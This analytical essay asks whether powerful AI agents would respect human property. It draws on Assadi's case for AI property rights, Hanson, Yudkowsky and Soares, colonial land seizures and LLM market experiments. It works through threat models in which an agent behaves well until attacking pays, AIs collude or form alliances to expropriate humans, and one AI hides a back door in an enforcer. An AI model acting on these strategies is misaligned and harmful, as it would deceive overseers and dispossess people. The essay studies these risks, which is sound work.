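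An agent that plans ahead can wait to attack until its chance of winning is high enough. If Birch would gain 10 by winning a fight and lose 90 through injury if defeated, attacking with an 85% chance of winning this year would lose it 5 on average. If it expects a 95% chance next year, attacking then would gain it 5 on average, so it would do best to respect the owner for now and keep improving. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect owners once it no longer has anything to fear from them, because an agent that is only waiting would have the same record up to that point as one that respects owners for their own sake.

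## Whether AI agents would protect human property to protect their own

An AI agent that robs only weak owners avoids dangerous fights, but it may alarm other AI agents. Most of them would be weaker than some rival and could wonder whether they will be robbed next. If enough of them opposed robbery for that reason, people might keep their property even when they could not defend it and had no useful work to sell.

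Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, compares people in a future full of powerful robots to retirees today. Everyone else could band together, kill the retirees and divide their savings. One reason they don't is that agreeing on a victim takes a lot of effort, so the victims have to be rich enough to make that effort worthwhile. Another is that a coalition that has done this once can do it again more easily, so its members have to fear becoming victims later. In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson imagined short people planning to kill all the tall people one night. The short people would know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends would be tall.

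In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi uses this reasoning to argue that AIs should be able to own property and earn wages. An AI with savings would be worse off if ownership became less secure. Salib and Goldstein assume in their case for AI rights that AIs will want human labour, whereas Assadi thinks people could be safe even if they lived entirely off what they owned.

One of Assadi's examples is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks Alaska is safe mainly because nobody would trust property rights after a seizure, and the economy would collapse.

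The seizure also wouldn't gain anyone much. Alaska would be worth about $3,000 to each of roughly 340 million Americans. Someone who owns $300,000 would become 1% richer, so an extra risk of about 1% that they lose everything would cancel the gain.

The same arithmetic applies to AIs. Suppose they divide all human property in proportion to what each AI already owns, and this gives each of them an extra risk *p* of losing everything. If they care only about what they own on average, they gain by taking when

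*p* < human share of all property.

If humans own half of everything, a 40% risk of losing their own property next is too small to deter AIs from taking it, but a 2% risk is enough if humans own only 1%. Fear of being next therefore protects people best when they have little left to take. While humans still hold most property, they have to rely much more on their own courts and armies.

### What Russia's collapse can show

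Assadi's evidence that expropriation ruins economies comes mainly from Russia. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce from peasants and eliminated private trade. Assadi told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population.

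Historians agree that this was an economic disaster, but expropriation was not its only cause. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928 and finds that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than scholars had thought, and correspondingly worse in the Civil War. This supports Assadi's argument by placing more of the collapse in the years of War Communism. But the Civil War was also destroying the economy in those years, and the paper attributes the trauma to the two wars together, so Assadi's percentages can't show how much of the damage came from expropriation.

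Russia would be an imperfect comparison even without the war. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and a peasant who expects to lose his harvest has good reason to plant less. But robbing a family that just collects rent reduces output only if the workers, human or AI, conclude that they could be robbed too.

### Owners who produce nothing

Filan's main objection is that property rights exist to help producers, by settling who uses what and rewarding people for working and investing. If humans did nothing useful in 2100, AIs could end human property rights and keep both benefits among themselves. He adds that a typical American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, whereas an AI that does everything important has little in common with a person who does nothing.

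Assadi replies that most AIs will one day produce nothing either. He imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. Type A AIs still do useful work when humans no longer can, but they expect better AIs to replace them eventually, and they will still own their savings then. If they help establish that owners who produce nothing can be robbed, they risk being robbed later themselves.

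Each kind of AI has this reason to protect human property only while it expects a better kind to follow. Filan points out that progress might eventually stop, leaving a best possible AI that never becomes obsolete. That AI would have no retirement to protect, and weaker AIs that expected it to rob them anyway would gain little by sparing humans now. Assadi answers that an AI can become obsolete without technical progress, because tastes and ways of running a company keep changing. For example, an AI that excels at making products for one children's fad may be useless for the next.

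He also thinks the strongest AIs would worry about frightening the weaker ones. Suppose the strongest do 60% of all work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might demand higher wages. Say the weaker AIs earn 40 a year and the humans' property yields 5 a year. The strongest AIs would still gain from the robbery if wages rose by 10%, which would cost them 4, but they would lose if wages rose by 15%, which would cost them 6.

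Filan points out that the strongest AIs would have a further temptation that the other states don't have with Alaska, because they could seize the computers that weaker AIs run on and fill them with copies of themselves. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own computers, which are much easier to ruin than land. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. Neither claims to know how hard future computers will be to break.

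### Where AIs could draw the line

Assadi's argument depends on whether AIs can limit robbery to humans and all trust that limit to last. An AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to object if seeing humans robbed leads it to conclude that anyone useless can be robbed. If it concludes instead that only humans can be robbed, it doesn't have to worry, because an obsolete AI is still an AI.

Hanson's example of retirees doesn't show whether AI agents would protect human property to protect their own, because young people have other reasons to protect retirees' property. They expect to grow old, and many love their parents. An AI may expect to retire in some sense, but it doesn't expect to become human.

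*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could easily respect each other's property without respecting humans' property. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. Two AIs could likewise promise never to touch each other's things without a deal, and see no need to pretend that most of the Earth belongs to humans. The article also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. People would soon run that city in practice, even if nobody could predict exactly when they would take over.

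Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can understand AIs well enough to make a deal. Filan answers that pigs have some notion of not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi excludes pigs because they don't themselves follow any rule against killing, but he admits that his reasoning might give him a reason to become a vegetarian again. If people expect stronger AIs to judge them by how they treat weaker creatures, they should start treating animals better. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the general public to be vegetarian, but that most of them still eat meat. This is weak evidence that expecting to be the weaker party doesn't reliably make people kinder.

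Critics in online discussions point out that groups of people have protected property among themselves while denying that protection to others. White Americans kept secure property and courts among themselves while enslaving Black people, from before independence until the 1860s. Between about 1760 and 1830, English landowners used acts of Parliament to enclose land that villagers had been entitled to use. Many villagers became landless labourers, but the landowners' own property stayed secure and enclosure probably helped to raise farm output. So one group can lose its property without the general collapse that Assadi describes.

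In other cases, the line between favoured and targeted groups has moved. Assadi cites a case in which members of the favoured group misjudged who belonged to it. Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

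An AI doesn't need to be certain that AIs would be robbed after humans to fear it. Suppose humans own 10% of everything, and an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that those taking human property plan to rob every owner who isn't useful. If the AI would eventually lose everything it had under that plan, the risk outweighs its share of the human property. If the chance were 5%, taking would be the better bet. Many AIs might therefore join the robbery because they were fairly confident, though not certain, that it would stop at humans.

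Better technology could make AIs more confident in one another. The supplement suggests that they might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Humans could not check such designs or propose their own. But an AI that fears obsolescence also has to worry about successors not yet built, and inspecting today's AIs doesn't establish what those will do. The AIs would also have to control how their successors are built, perhaps by building them together.

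AIs would find it harder to single out human property if it were mixed with their own. An AI might own shares in a firm alongside a human pension fund, or lend money to a company that people control. Taking the human property could then break contracts that AIs rely on. There might also be uploaded human minds and people with artificially enhanced brains, which would make it riskier for AIs to assume that everyone agreed on who counted as human.

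### Three other rules AIs might settle on

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to do the same. AIs would abandon it only if another focal point were worth the trouble of switching. He considers three alternatives: a single superintelligent AI could own everything, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating could own property, or only AIs could own property.

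He accepts that a single AI able to do everything for itself would have no rivals to frighten and no practical reason to spare anyone's property, but he doesn't think one is likely to appear suddenly. His estimate uses *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve AI software can keep accelerating their own progress, whereas below 1 the progress slows down.

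Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1, though the data are very noisy. But during an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own training data. He therefore gives an explosion a 5–10% chance. If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to gain abilities unevenly and to spend years working with people and acquiring property under human law.

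If AIs could coordinate perfectly, they could rob humans without needing property rights among themselves, but Assadi argues that even rational AIs could hide information from one another and break their promises. Sharing source code would help less than one might expect, because AIs built on neural networks can't understand even their own workings. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

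AIs could exclude humans without coordinating perfectly, and could still disagree about everything else. Assadi points out that Amazon, despite its lawyers and software, doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But Amazon is subject to courts and police it doesn't control, so the example shows that law can protect a weak owner when someone other than the stronger party enforces it.

Assadi disputes that AIs would adopt a rule that only AIs can own property. He argues that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side feels it has to carry out. He expects mixed alliances of humans and AIs, and later rival alliances of AIs, to be more likely than all AIs uniting against all humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a division between all AIs and all humans more likely,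 and compares this to slave revolts in Rome and Haiti, which led to indiscriminate killing of free people.

This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would fight a war of extermination, but human owners could lose a great deal without one. Several rival alliances of AIs could each take nearby human land and defend what they held against the others. They would only have to agree, perhaps tacitly, not to punish one another for robbing humans.

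### How one robbery could lead to the next

A numerical example illustrates Hanson's point about coalitions. Suppose each victim group owns 12 units of resources, and organising the first robbery uses 20. The second uses 10 and the third 5, because the robbers have learned to trust one another. They lose 8 on the first robbery, then gain 2 and 7, so after three rounds they are 1 ahead. A coalition that was sure to stay together would go ahead, but members who might become the third victims would not take part.

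Hanson adds that groups with many ties to the rest of society are harder to rob. They would hear early about any plan to rob them, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest another victim. He thinks people would be safe if robots became powerful gradually and peacefully, under the same law people use with each other.

Filan worries that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of robbing somebody, and that after one robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI robs somebody is about 10% with 20 AIs, 39% with 100, and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi's argument depends on having many different AIs, so that none can act alone, but having more of them also makes a first robbery more likely.

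Assadi calls this possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggests that AIs might police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Whether one robbery leads to others then depends on how quickly other AIs respond. If they stop it and return the property, the rule against robbery may become stronger. If they wait to see what others do, AIs that would have preferred secure property may start robbing because they no longer expect property to stay secure.

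### The conditions Assadi accepts

Assadi told Filan that the argument assumes many kinds of AI with different levels of ability, and weakens if one AI quickly surpasses everyone. He also excludes AIs that specifically want to harm people. He wants AIs to enter the property system while they still need it. In Tasmania, the closest case he knows to a total expropriation that clearly benefited the people who carried it out, the settlers and inhabitants had never shared a property system.

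Assadi wouldn't give property rights to the AIs of early 2026, because he thinks an owner should have goals that persist from one situation to another. But if AIs develop such goals only shortly before they stop needing people, they will have little time to come to depend on human law.

Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough personal guesses that exclude smaller losses. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the economy. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property through wages and investment, but thinks some people will still lose theirs in wars and revolutions.

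He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks values will drift as people and AIs choose which models to build and copy. He wants property rights to protect people after that drift. But respect for property can drift too if AIs that lack it grow faster.

### Who would pay to protect human owners

Every AI could want secure property and still leave the work of protecting it to others. Suppose 100 equally large AI lineages share an economy, and one of them takes a farm worth 10. Other owners become nervous and invest less, which costs the lineages 50 in total. The lineage that took the farm bears only 0.5 of that loss, so it gains 9.5 overall.

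The 49 states in the Alaska example would decide together and bear nearly all the damage. A lineage that robs a farm on its own bears only part of the damage it does, because the robbery also makes everyone else's property less secure. Assadi makes a similar point about AI companies. He recalls a debate in the Virginia legislature after Nat Turner's slave rebellion, in which one speaker compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the owner but endangers the neighbours. Assadi thinks a company that mistreats its AIs would likewise bear only part of the risk of a revolt.

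Suppose Alder could have stopped Birch by spending 5. That would have saved the economy 50, but Alder's share of the saving is only 0.5. The other lineages face the same choice, so each would rather another lineage stopped Birch. If Alder spends the 5, it falls behind all the lineages that didn't. Selection can therefore disfavor lineages that defend other people's property, as well as those that merely respect it.

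A very large lineage has more reason to protect human property. If one lineage owned a quarter of the economy, it would lose 12.5 from the general alarm, so it would not take the farm for 10 and would spend 5 to stop Birch. But people would then depend on a lineage that was close to being able to dominate everyone else.

Assadi's mechanism partly avoids this problem, because nervous AIs don't have to make a sacrifice for the common good. If Alder fears that Birch will rob it, it is in Alder's own interest to demand payment in advance or refuse to share a data centre. If others do the same, Birch finds it harder to borrow, hire and trade, so it grows more slowly. But this only puts Birch at a disadvantage if they distrust it more than they distrust other lineages. If they become nervous about property in general, everyone loses about equally and Birch keeps its lead. And if they are confident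 that Birch robs only humans, they have no reason to avoid it.

The 100 lineages could share the burden through a tax. If each contributed 0.05, together they would raise the 5 it takes to stop Birch, and each would save 0.5. Somebody would have to collect the tax from lineages that preferred not to pay, and the AIs acting as police would need a reason not to take the farms themselves. Human police forces can rely on most officers being unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. One critic of AI property rights argues that AIs may lack this attachment to rules, in which case any of the AI police might steal.

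The taxpayers would also have to agree to protect humans. If protecting only AI property cost less, they might choose that, unless they feared the exclusion would spread to other owners. People with valuable land could offer to pay for protection, and competition among protectors might keep the price down. But a protector strong enough to keep Birch off the land could also take it, so the owners would need other AIs willing to stop the protector.

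## What colonial competition did to indigenous landholders

In the nineteenth century, European governments and settlers competed with one another for land in Africa, North America and the Pacific, and most of the indigenous landholders could not have held them off for long. These cases can test whether rivalry among strong parties speeds up the taking of land from weak ones. The takers' strength alone explains much of what happened, so the most useful evidence comes from times and places where rivals appeared or disappeared while that strength stayed roughly the same.

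### The race for claims in Africa

In July 1884, the German envoy Gustav Nachtigal signed a treaty with rulers on the Cameroon coast and raised the German flag. The British consul, Edward Hewett, arrived five days later to offer a British treaty. British merchants had traded there for decades, and local rulers had asked for British protection, but the British government had been reluctant to pay for another colony. It sent Hewett because it feared that France would claim the coast and shut British traders out. Neither Britain nor Germany became much stronger that summer, so the timing is hard to explain without rivalry.

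Over a longer period, the effect of rivalry between European states is harder to separate from the effect of their growing strength. They controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths in 1914. In the same decades, quinine, steamboats and machine guns made conquest much easier, so a single European power without rivals might also have taken a great deal of land, though probably more slowly.

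Fourteen governments, none of them African, took part in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. They agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and the Niger. They also agreed that a state claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. The conference did not divide the continent, though people often say it did. European governments drew most of the inland borders later, often in deals between two of them. The conference shows that rivals can cooperate well enough to avoid fighting each other while excluding the land's owners.

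But a colonial government could rule a territory without taking its farms. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, the colonial government proposed a law in 1897 that would have given it control over much of the land. Chiefs and lawyers campaigned against the bill, and the government withdrew it. African farmers kept most of their land, and by 1911 they were producing more cocoa than farmers in any other country. In Kenya and Southern Rhodesia, where Europeans came to farm, colonial governments took much of the best land for them.

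King Leopold II of Belgium had no rivals inside the Congo Free State once other governments had recognised it. He still decreed in 1885 that all "vacant" land belonged to the state, including forests that villagers used, and his agents later forced people to collect rubber there. Competition among European powers therefore affected who ruled and how soon, but whether Africans then lost their land depended more on what the new ruler wanted it for.

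### When rivals needed Indian allies

In North America, rivalry between European powers gave Indian landowners some protection. The legal historian Stuart Banner thinks the early English settlers were too weak to seize the land they wanted, according to Eric Foner's 2006 review of Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land*. Later, while France and England competed for Indian allies, wholesale seizure would have driven tribes to the rival power. Indians could also play one buyer off against another. By the 1760s, a colonial land dealer complained that it was hard to get land from them without paying too much.

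The same rivalry could also speed up the taking of land. In February 1803, France was about to take over New Orleans, and Thomas Jefferson expected tribes to resist selling once they could hope for French protection. He therefore wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, urging him to get as much land as he could quickly.

Competition among settlers did not help Indigenous landowners, because a family that waited for a lawful sale risked finding the best valley occupied, whatever it thought of the owners' rights. Britain's Proclamation of 1763 closed the land west of the Appalachians to settlement, but settlers went anyway. George Washington told his agents to secretly buy as much land there as they could. In the 1780s, federal troops evicted squatters from treaty land north of the Ohio River, but more came.

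Foner argues that independence made the Indians' position much worse. The British government had tried to avoid conflict with them, whereas the new governments answered to voters who wanted Indian land and to speculators who already claimed it. The federal government also expected to earn much of its income by reselling that land. At first it treated the Indians who had sided with Britain as having forfeited their land, but fighting them all would have been ruinously expensive, so by the 1790s it was buying land by treaty again.

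### How sale shaded into seizure

The Supreme Court confirmed the American ban on competing offers for Indian land in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), holding that only the federal government could acquire it, by purchase or just war. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, points out that the ban also protected Indians from fraudulent land companies.

Kades (2000), in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, describes the ruling as part of a system that let colonists acquire the continent at the lowest cost to themselves. Settlers contributed to this much more by spreading disease and killing off game than by waging war. Kades thinks Europeans would have been more brutal or more humane if either had been cheaper. Like Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, he rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading.

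Banner, in *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, likewise argues that the loss was neither simply coerced nor simply consensual. Foner agrees that purchases were common but thinks Banner plays down the wars behind them. For example, an American army defeated an Indian alliance at Fallen Timbers in 1794, and a treaty the next year transferred most of Ohio for a fee. After the Creek War, Andrew Jackson imposed a treaty in 1814 that took much of Georgia and Alabama. Foner also objects that Banner gives no figures for his claim that Americans bought much more land than they conquered.

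However one classifies the sales, tribes in the contiguous United States lost most of their land. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares their earliest documented lands with those they have today. The area where at least one tribe had a recorded presence fell from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. The loss is 98.9% if land that several tribes used is counted once for each tribe. About 42% of the tribes have no officially recognised land, and the rest hold, on average, 2.6% of their former area.

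Farrell and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it counts a whole county as historical land if a tribe held any of it, but measures today's land in much smaller units. Missing records have the opposite effect. Neither problem is likely to change the overall result much. But the study compares only two points in time, so its figures cannot show whether tribes lost land faster where more rivals wanted it.

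### Who gained from Cherokee removal

Assadi uses the Cherokees to argue that taking everything from a weaker people is usually a mistake. In his account, Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, an interview with Filan, Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" that made economic sense, though he doesn't claim it was just. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and an American style of government, but Jackson's administration still expelled them. Assadi thinks the expulsion made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later Indian wars worse.

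Foner points out that Indians had been farming for centuries before Jefferson set out to teach them. Jefferson's policy was also less gentle than Assadi's summary suggests. In the same 1803 letter, he hoped influential Indians would run up debts at government trading posts and have to sell land to repay them.

Cherokee land became more tempting after prospectors found gold on it in the late 1820s. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and two years later Georgia began to give Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Jackson did nothing to make the state obey. In 1835, a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed away all the tribe's land in the east for $5 million. Soldiers drove out most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838. Roughly 16,000 people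 had to leave, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

Planters, land speculators and Georgia's lottery winners gained. Foner notes that Jackson's earlier treaty with the Creeks had opened the Deep South to new slave plantations, and Cherokee land added to the supply of land for them. The losers were mainly the Indians, the enslaved people forced to work the new plantations, and soldiers and taxpayers. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American soldiers and a similar number of Seminoles.

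Assadi may therefore be right that removal left the United States as a whole worse off. The distrust he describes is plausible, and battles did begin to outnumber treaties in the 1840s, but the new standing army could also explain that change. He doesn't estimate how much of the later fighting removal caused. Tribes had other reasons to fight, such as settlers and railways crossing their hunting grounds.

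Even if Assadi is right about the country, removal could have been rational for the people who pushed for it. A Georgia farmer who won 160 acres in the lottery paid almost nothing towards a war in Florida. Assadi partly blames the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Those settlers were in the same position as a lineage that robs a farm and leaves others to bear most of the damage.

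The case also weakens Assadi's claim that people are safer once they share a property system with those who could rob them. The Cherokees had a written constitution, farms, and treaties with the United States, and they had won in the US Supreme Court. They still lost their land because neither Georgia nor the president would enforce the judgment.

### One buyer and many buyers in New Zealand

New Zealand is a better test because the law switched between allowing one buyer and many while Britain stayed in charge. Britain had recognised the Maori as owners of the whole country, but their holdings fell from over 60 million acres in 1800 to 7 million in 1911, much of it poor farmland. The colonial government confiscated a few million acres after the wars of the mid-1800s. Public and private British buyers purchased most of the other land the Maori lost (Banner 2000, *Conquest by Contract*).

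The first race for land came in 1839 and early 1840, just before Britain took control of New Zealand. Speculators expected the country to become a colony and land prices to rise, so they hurried to sign deeds. The New Zealand Company claimed to have bought about 20 million acres for goods worth some £45,000, roughly a halfpenny an acre, and was reselling land at a pound an acre. By some counts, the speculators' claims added up to more than the country's total area.

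Most of these deeds were worthless because the people who signed them often had no right to sell. A government commission later examined claims to 9.3 million acres, upheld only 468,000, and returned the other 8.8 million to the Maori. This is the clearest case here of rivals racing to take land and of a central authority undoing most of what they did.

The same government then became the only buyer. The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (1840) gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Maori land, known as pre-emption, and an 1841 law voided unauthorised private purchases. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopaedia, the Crown probably introduced the rule because it was standard practice in British colonies, and partly to protect Maori from private buyers. About two-thirds of the country changed hands by deed under this system.

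A single buyer can pay a low price without threatening anyone. Suppose Alder and Birch would each pay up to 150 for a site whose owner would accept anything above 40. The owner gets close to 150 if they bid against each other, but may get little more than 40 if they agree that only Birch will bid.

The Crown did much the same. By 1844 it had paid a little over £4,000 for land and received more than £40,000 from reselling land to settlers. Between 1846 and 1853 it bought 32.6 million acres, nearly half the country, for less than a halfpenny an acre on average. Most of this was in the South Island, where fewer than 3,000 people lived.

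In the Hawke's Bay district, the Crown paid a bit over six pence an acre between 1851 and 1862. Private buyers paid over thirteen shillings between 1865 and 1873, about 27 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the plots differed in quality and land prices may have risen between the two periods. But later figures also show the government paying less, about 53% of what private buyers paid between 1871 and 1884.

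Pre-emption could also slow sales. In the early 1840s the colonial government could afford to buy very little, which angered Maori who wanted to sell. Governor Robert FitzRoy allowed private purchases in 1844, at first for a fee of ten shillings an acre and then for a penny an acre. The British government recalled him, and the colony restored pre-emption in 1846.

By the mid-1850s, many North Island tribes had joined what became the King movement and agreed not to sell land. Such agreements usually collapse, because scarcity raises the price and tempts somebody to sell. The Crown was the only buyer, which had kept prices down. Banner thinks the movement held together partly because the Crown would not raise its offers, so an owner who broke the agreement gained nothing extra.

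### What followed when the monopoly ended

The government broke this resistance by changing who could sell. The Native Lands Act of 1865 set up a Native Land Court to award titles that individual Maori could sell to private buyers. Until then, a minority could stop the sale of a large block because it needed rough agreement across the tribe. The Act let a minority start a sale without that agreement.

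Suppose 500 people own a block of land together, and one who is in debt leases their share to a settler. English law lets each co-owner use the whole block, so the settler grazes his cattle on all of it. The other 499 cannot legally remove him and cannot afford cattle of their own. They can sell him their shares or watch him use the land without paying them. Because each expects some of the others to give in, even people who want to keep the land have reason to sell.

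Parliament required the consent of a majority of owners in 1869 and of every owner in 1873. Banner thinks this only made settlers pressure owners earlier, before signing a contract. Owners had similar fears about mining in the gold district of Hauraki, where one who refused to lease to miners could expect a co-owner to lease the same land. Rivalry among owners therefore mattered as much as rivalry among buyers.

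The Maori sold about 11 million acres of the North Island through the new system between 1865 and 1899, or about a third of a million acres a year. The Crown had bought more than four million acres a year between 1846 and 1853. Those purchases included land in the South Island, which was much emptier, so the two rates are weak evidence of how fast each system would have worked on the same land. The reform also introduced individual titles and private buyers at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

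The monopoly soon returned in part. From 1871, the government could publish a notice barring rival bids for land it wanted for certain purposes, and from 1877 it could do so for any purpose. In some districts, officials let Maori owners buy goods on government credit. Owners who fell behind could not sell the land to anyone else to clear the debt, so the government could practically set the price. Jefferson had hoped for a similar result from trading-post debts.

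Maori sellers gained little from the money they received for their land. Thomson, in *Buying the Land, Selling the Land by Richard Boast*, reports Boast's finding that the government bought 4.2 million acres between 1890 and 1920 for about £3.5 million. Shared equally, that would have given each Maori person about £3 a year. Banner thinks the Maori would have ended up much poorer even if every buyer had been honest and every seller had invested wisely, because the British wrote the rules of the market.

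*Conquest by Contract* suggests that how well each side is organised matters, as well as how many rivals there are. The British had one government and one purchasing department, and they faced many tribes with old quarrels. A cartel of AI buyers would therefore be bad for human owners, and so would any law that let one indebted co-owner put everybody else's share at risk.

### Dispossession without a treaty in Tasmania

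Britain settled Tasmania in 1803 partly to keep France from doing so. This rivalry helps explain when the British arrived, but no other power was competing for the island as they took it from its inhabitants over the next three decades.

Britain took land in Australia without buying it or signing a treaty. Banner's *Possessing the Pacific* calls this policy "terra nullius by design", meaning that the government treated the land as if it belonged to nobody. The same empire recognised the Maori as owners less than forty years later. In Tasmania, settlers wanted pasture for sheep, and convicts supplied much of their labour. Fighting grew much worse in the 1820s, and in 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people out, but the men caught very few. By 1835 the government had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders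 Island, where many died.

Assadi accepts that total expropriation benefited the settlers in Tasmania, but stresses that the technological gap was enormous and that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. However, the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson travelled among the survivors and persuaded many of them to leave by making promises, so some kind of negotiation was possible. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, although many Aboriginal Tasmanians today trace their descent to women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

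Tasmania shows that a single power can take nearly everything even without pressure from a rival. The United States also had no rival power on Cherokee land well before it forced the Cherokee out in 1838, since Spain had given up Florida and Britain had made peace. Both cases show that removing rival governments is not enough to protect weak owners. They don't show what a power would do if its own members didn't compete with each other, because individual settlers in both places still competed for good land.

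### Conquered peoples who kept land

Conquest has often left owners with much of what they had. Assadi points out that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands after the Spanish conquest, and that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. In India, the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, to independent India.

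These owners had something their conquerors needed. Tlaxcala had supplied thousands of soldiers against the Aztecs. On AXRP, Assadi explains that the Spanish kept Aztec nobles because people already obeyed them, which made the country easier to run. He tells a similar story about the Mongols, who considered killing the Chinese and turning their farmland into pasture until an adviser suggested taxing the farmers instead.

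British policy in India changed when the British saw more clearly how much they depended on India's princes. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company took over several princely states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, although no rival power threatened to take them first. Britain stopped annexing states in this way after the great rebellion of 1857, in which many princes stayed loyal, even though it had become no weaker and faced no new competitor. At independence, princes still ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

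### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AI agents in a multipolar world would resemble settlers on the American frontier more than the governments at the Berlin Conference. There would be many of them competing for land, among other things, and each would have reason to take the best site before another did. If courts protected owners as poorly as the federal courts protected the Cherokees from Georgia, a few cautious agents could not protect the owners by holding back.

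Disease is an important difference between colonial competition and competition with AI agents. Epidemics killed a large share of the people of the Americas, often before settlers arrived in numbers, and left survivors with more land than they could use or defend. AI agents don't spread disease to their neighbors. Pollution from their factories could make land less useful to its owners, as the killing of game did, but only after competition had begun.

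Ideology makes the colonial record a worse guide to the effects of competition alone. Many colonists believed that Indians and Aboriginal people had no proper claim to land they didn't farm in a European way. Assadi attributes Jackson's policy partly to racism. If such beliefs caused much of the taking, AI agents without them might take less under the same competitive pressure. The selection argument is meant to hold even without hostility, but none of the four cases tests it under that condition.

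Landholders were safest where their rulers depended on them, as in Hyderabad and the Gold Coast. AI agents may also depend on people for some years. Later, they might take human land as settlers in Tasmania took pasture that they could use without the people who lived there.

Colonial history is better evidence about the fear that someone else will take the land first than about selection, because it mostly shows how people behaved and seldom which kinds of colony grew fastest. The English and French colonies in North America come closest to a test of selection. Foner says the English were less interested in Indian labour and trade than the French or Spanish were, and displaced the Indians more thoroughly. By 1750 the British mainland colonies had more than a million people, while French Canada, which relied heavily on the fur trade, had well under a hundred thousand. France lost Canada in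 the war that followed. This fits the idea that colonies which take land outgrow colonies which trade with its owners. But the English colonies also had a milder climate and attracted far more migrants from Europe, so they might have outgrown the French ones even if they had paid a fair price for all their land.

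## What experiments with AI agents show about taking and trading

Researchers can rerun simulated societies of AI agents under different rules, which they can't do with colonial history. To test the selection argument directly, an experiment would have to copy successful agents, let them take from an owner who couldn't retaliate, and measure whether agents that took resources grew faster. The closest experiments do only part of this, and many have very few runs.

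The agents in these experiments run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results depend partly on how the models behave and partly on the experiments' rules, which often determine in advance whether an agent gains from stealing.

### Selection in a market without theft

Some of the clearest evidence of selection comes from a market in which agents couldn't take anything from each other. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

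Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and over ten runs average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Nobody told the agents about the payments or how they were doing, so they couldn't have decided to do careless work for profit. In a control that removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance.

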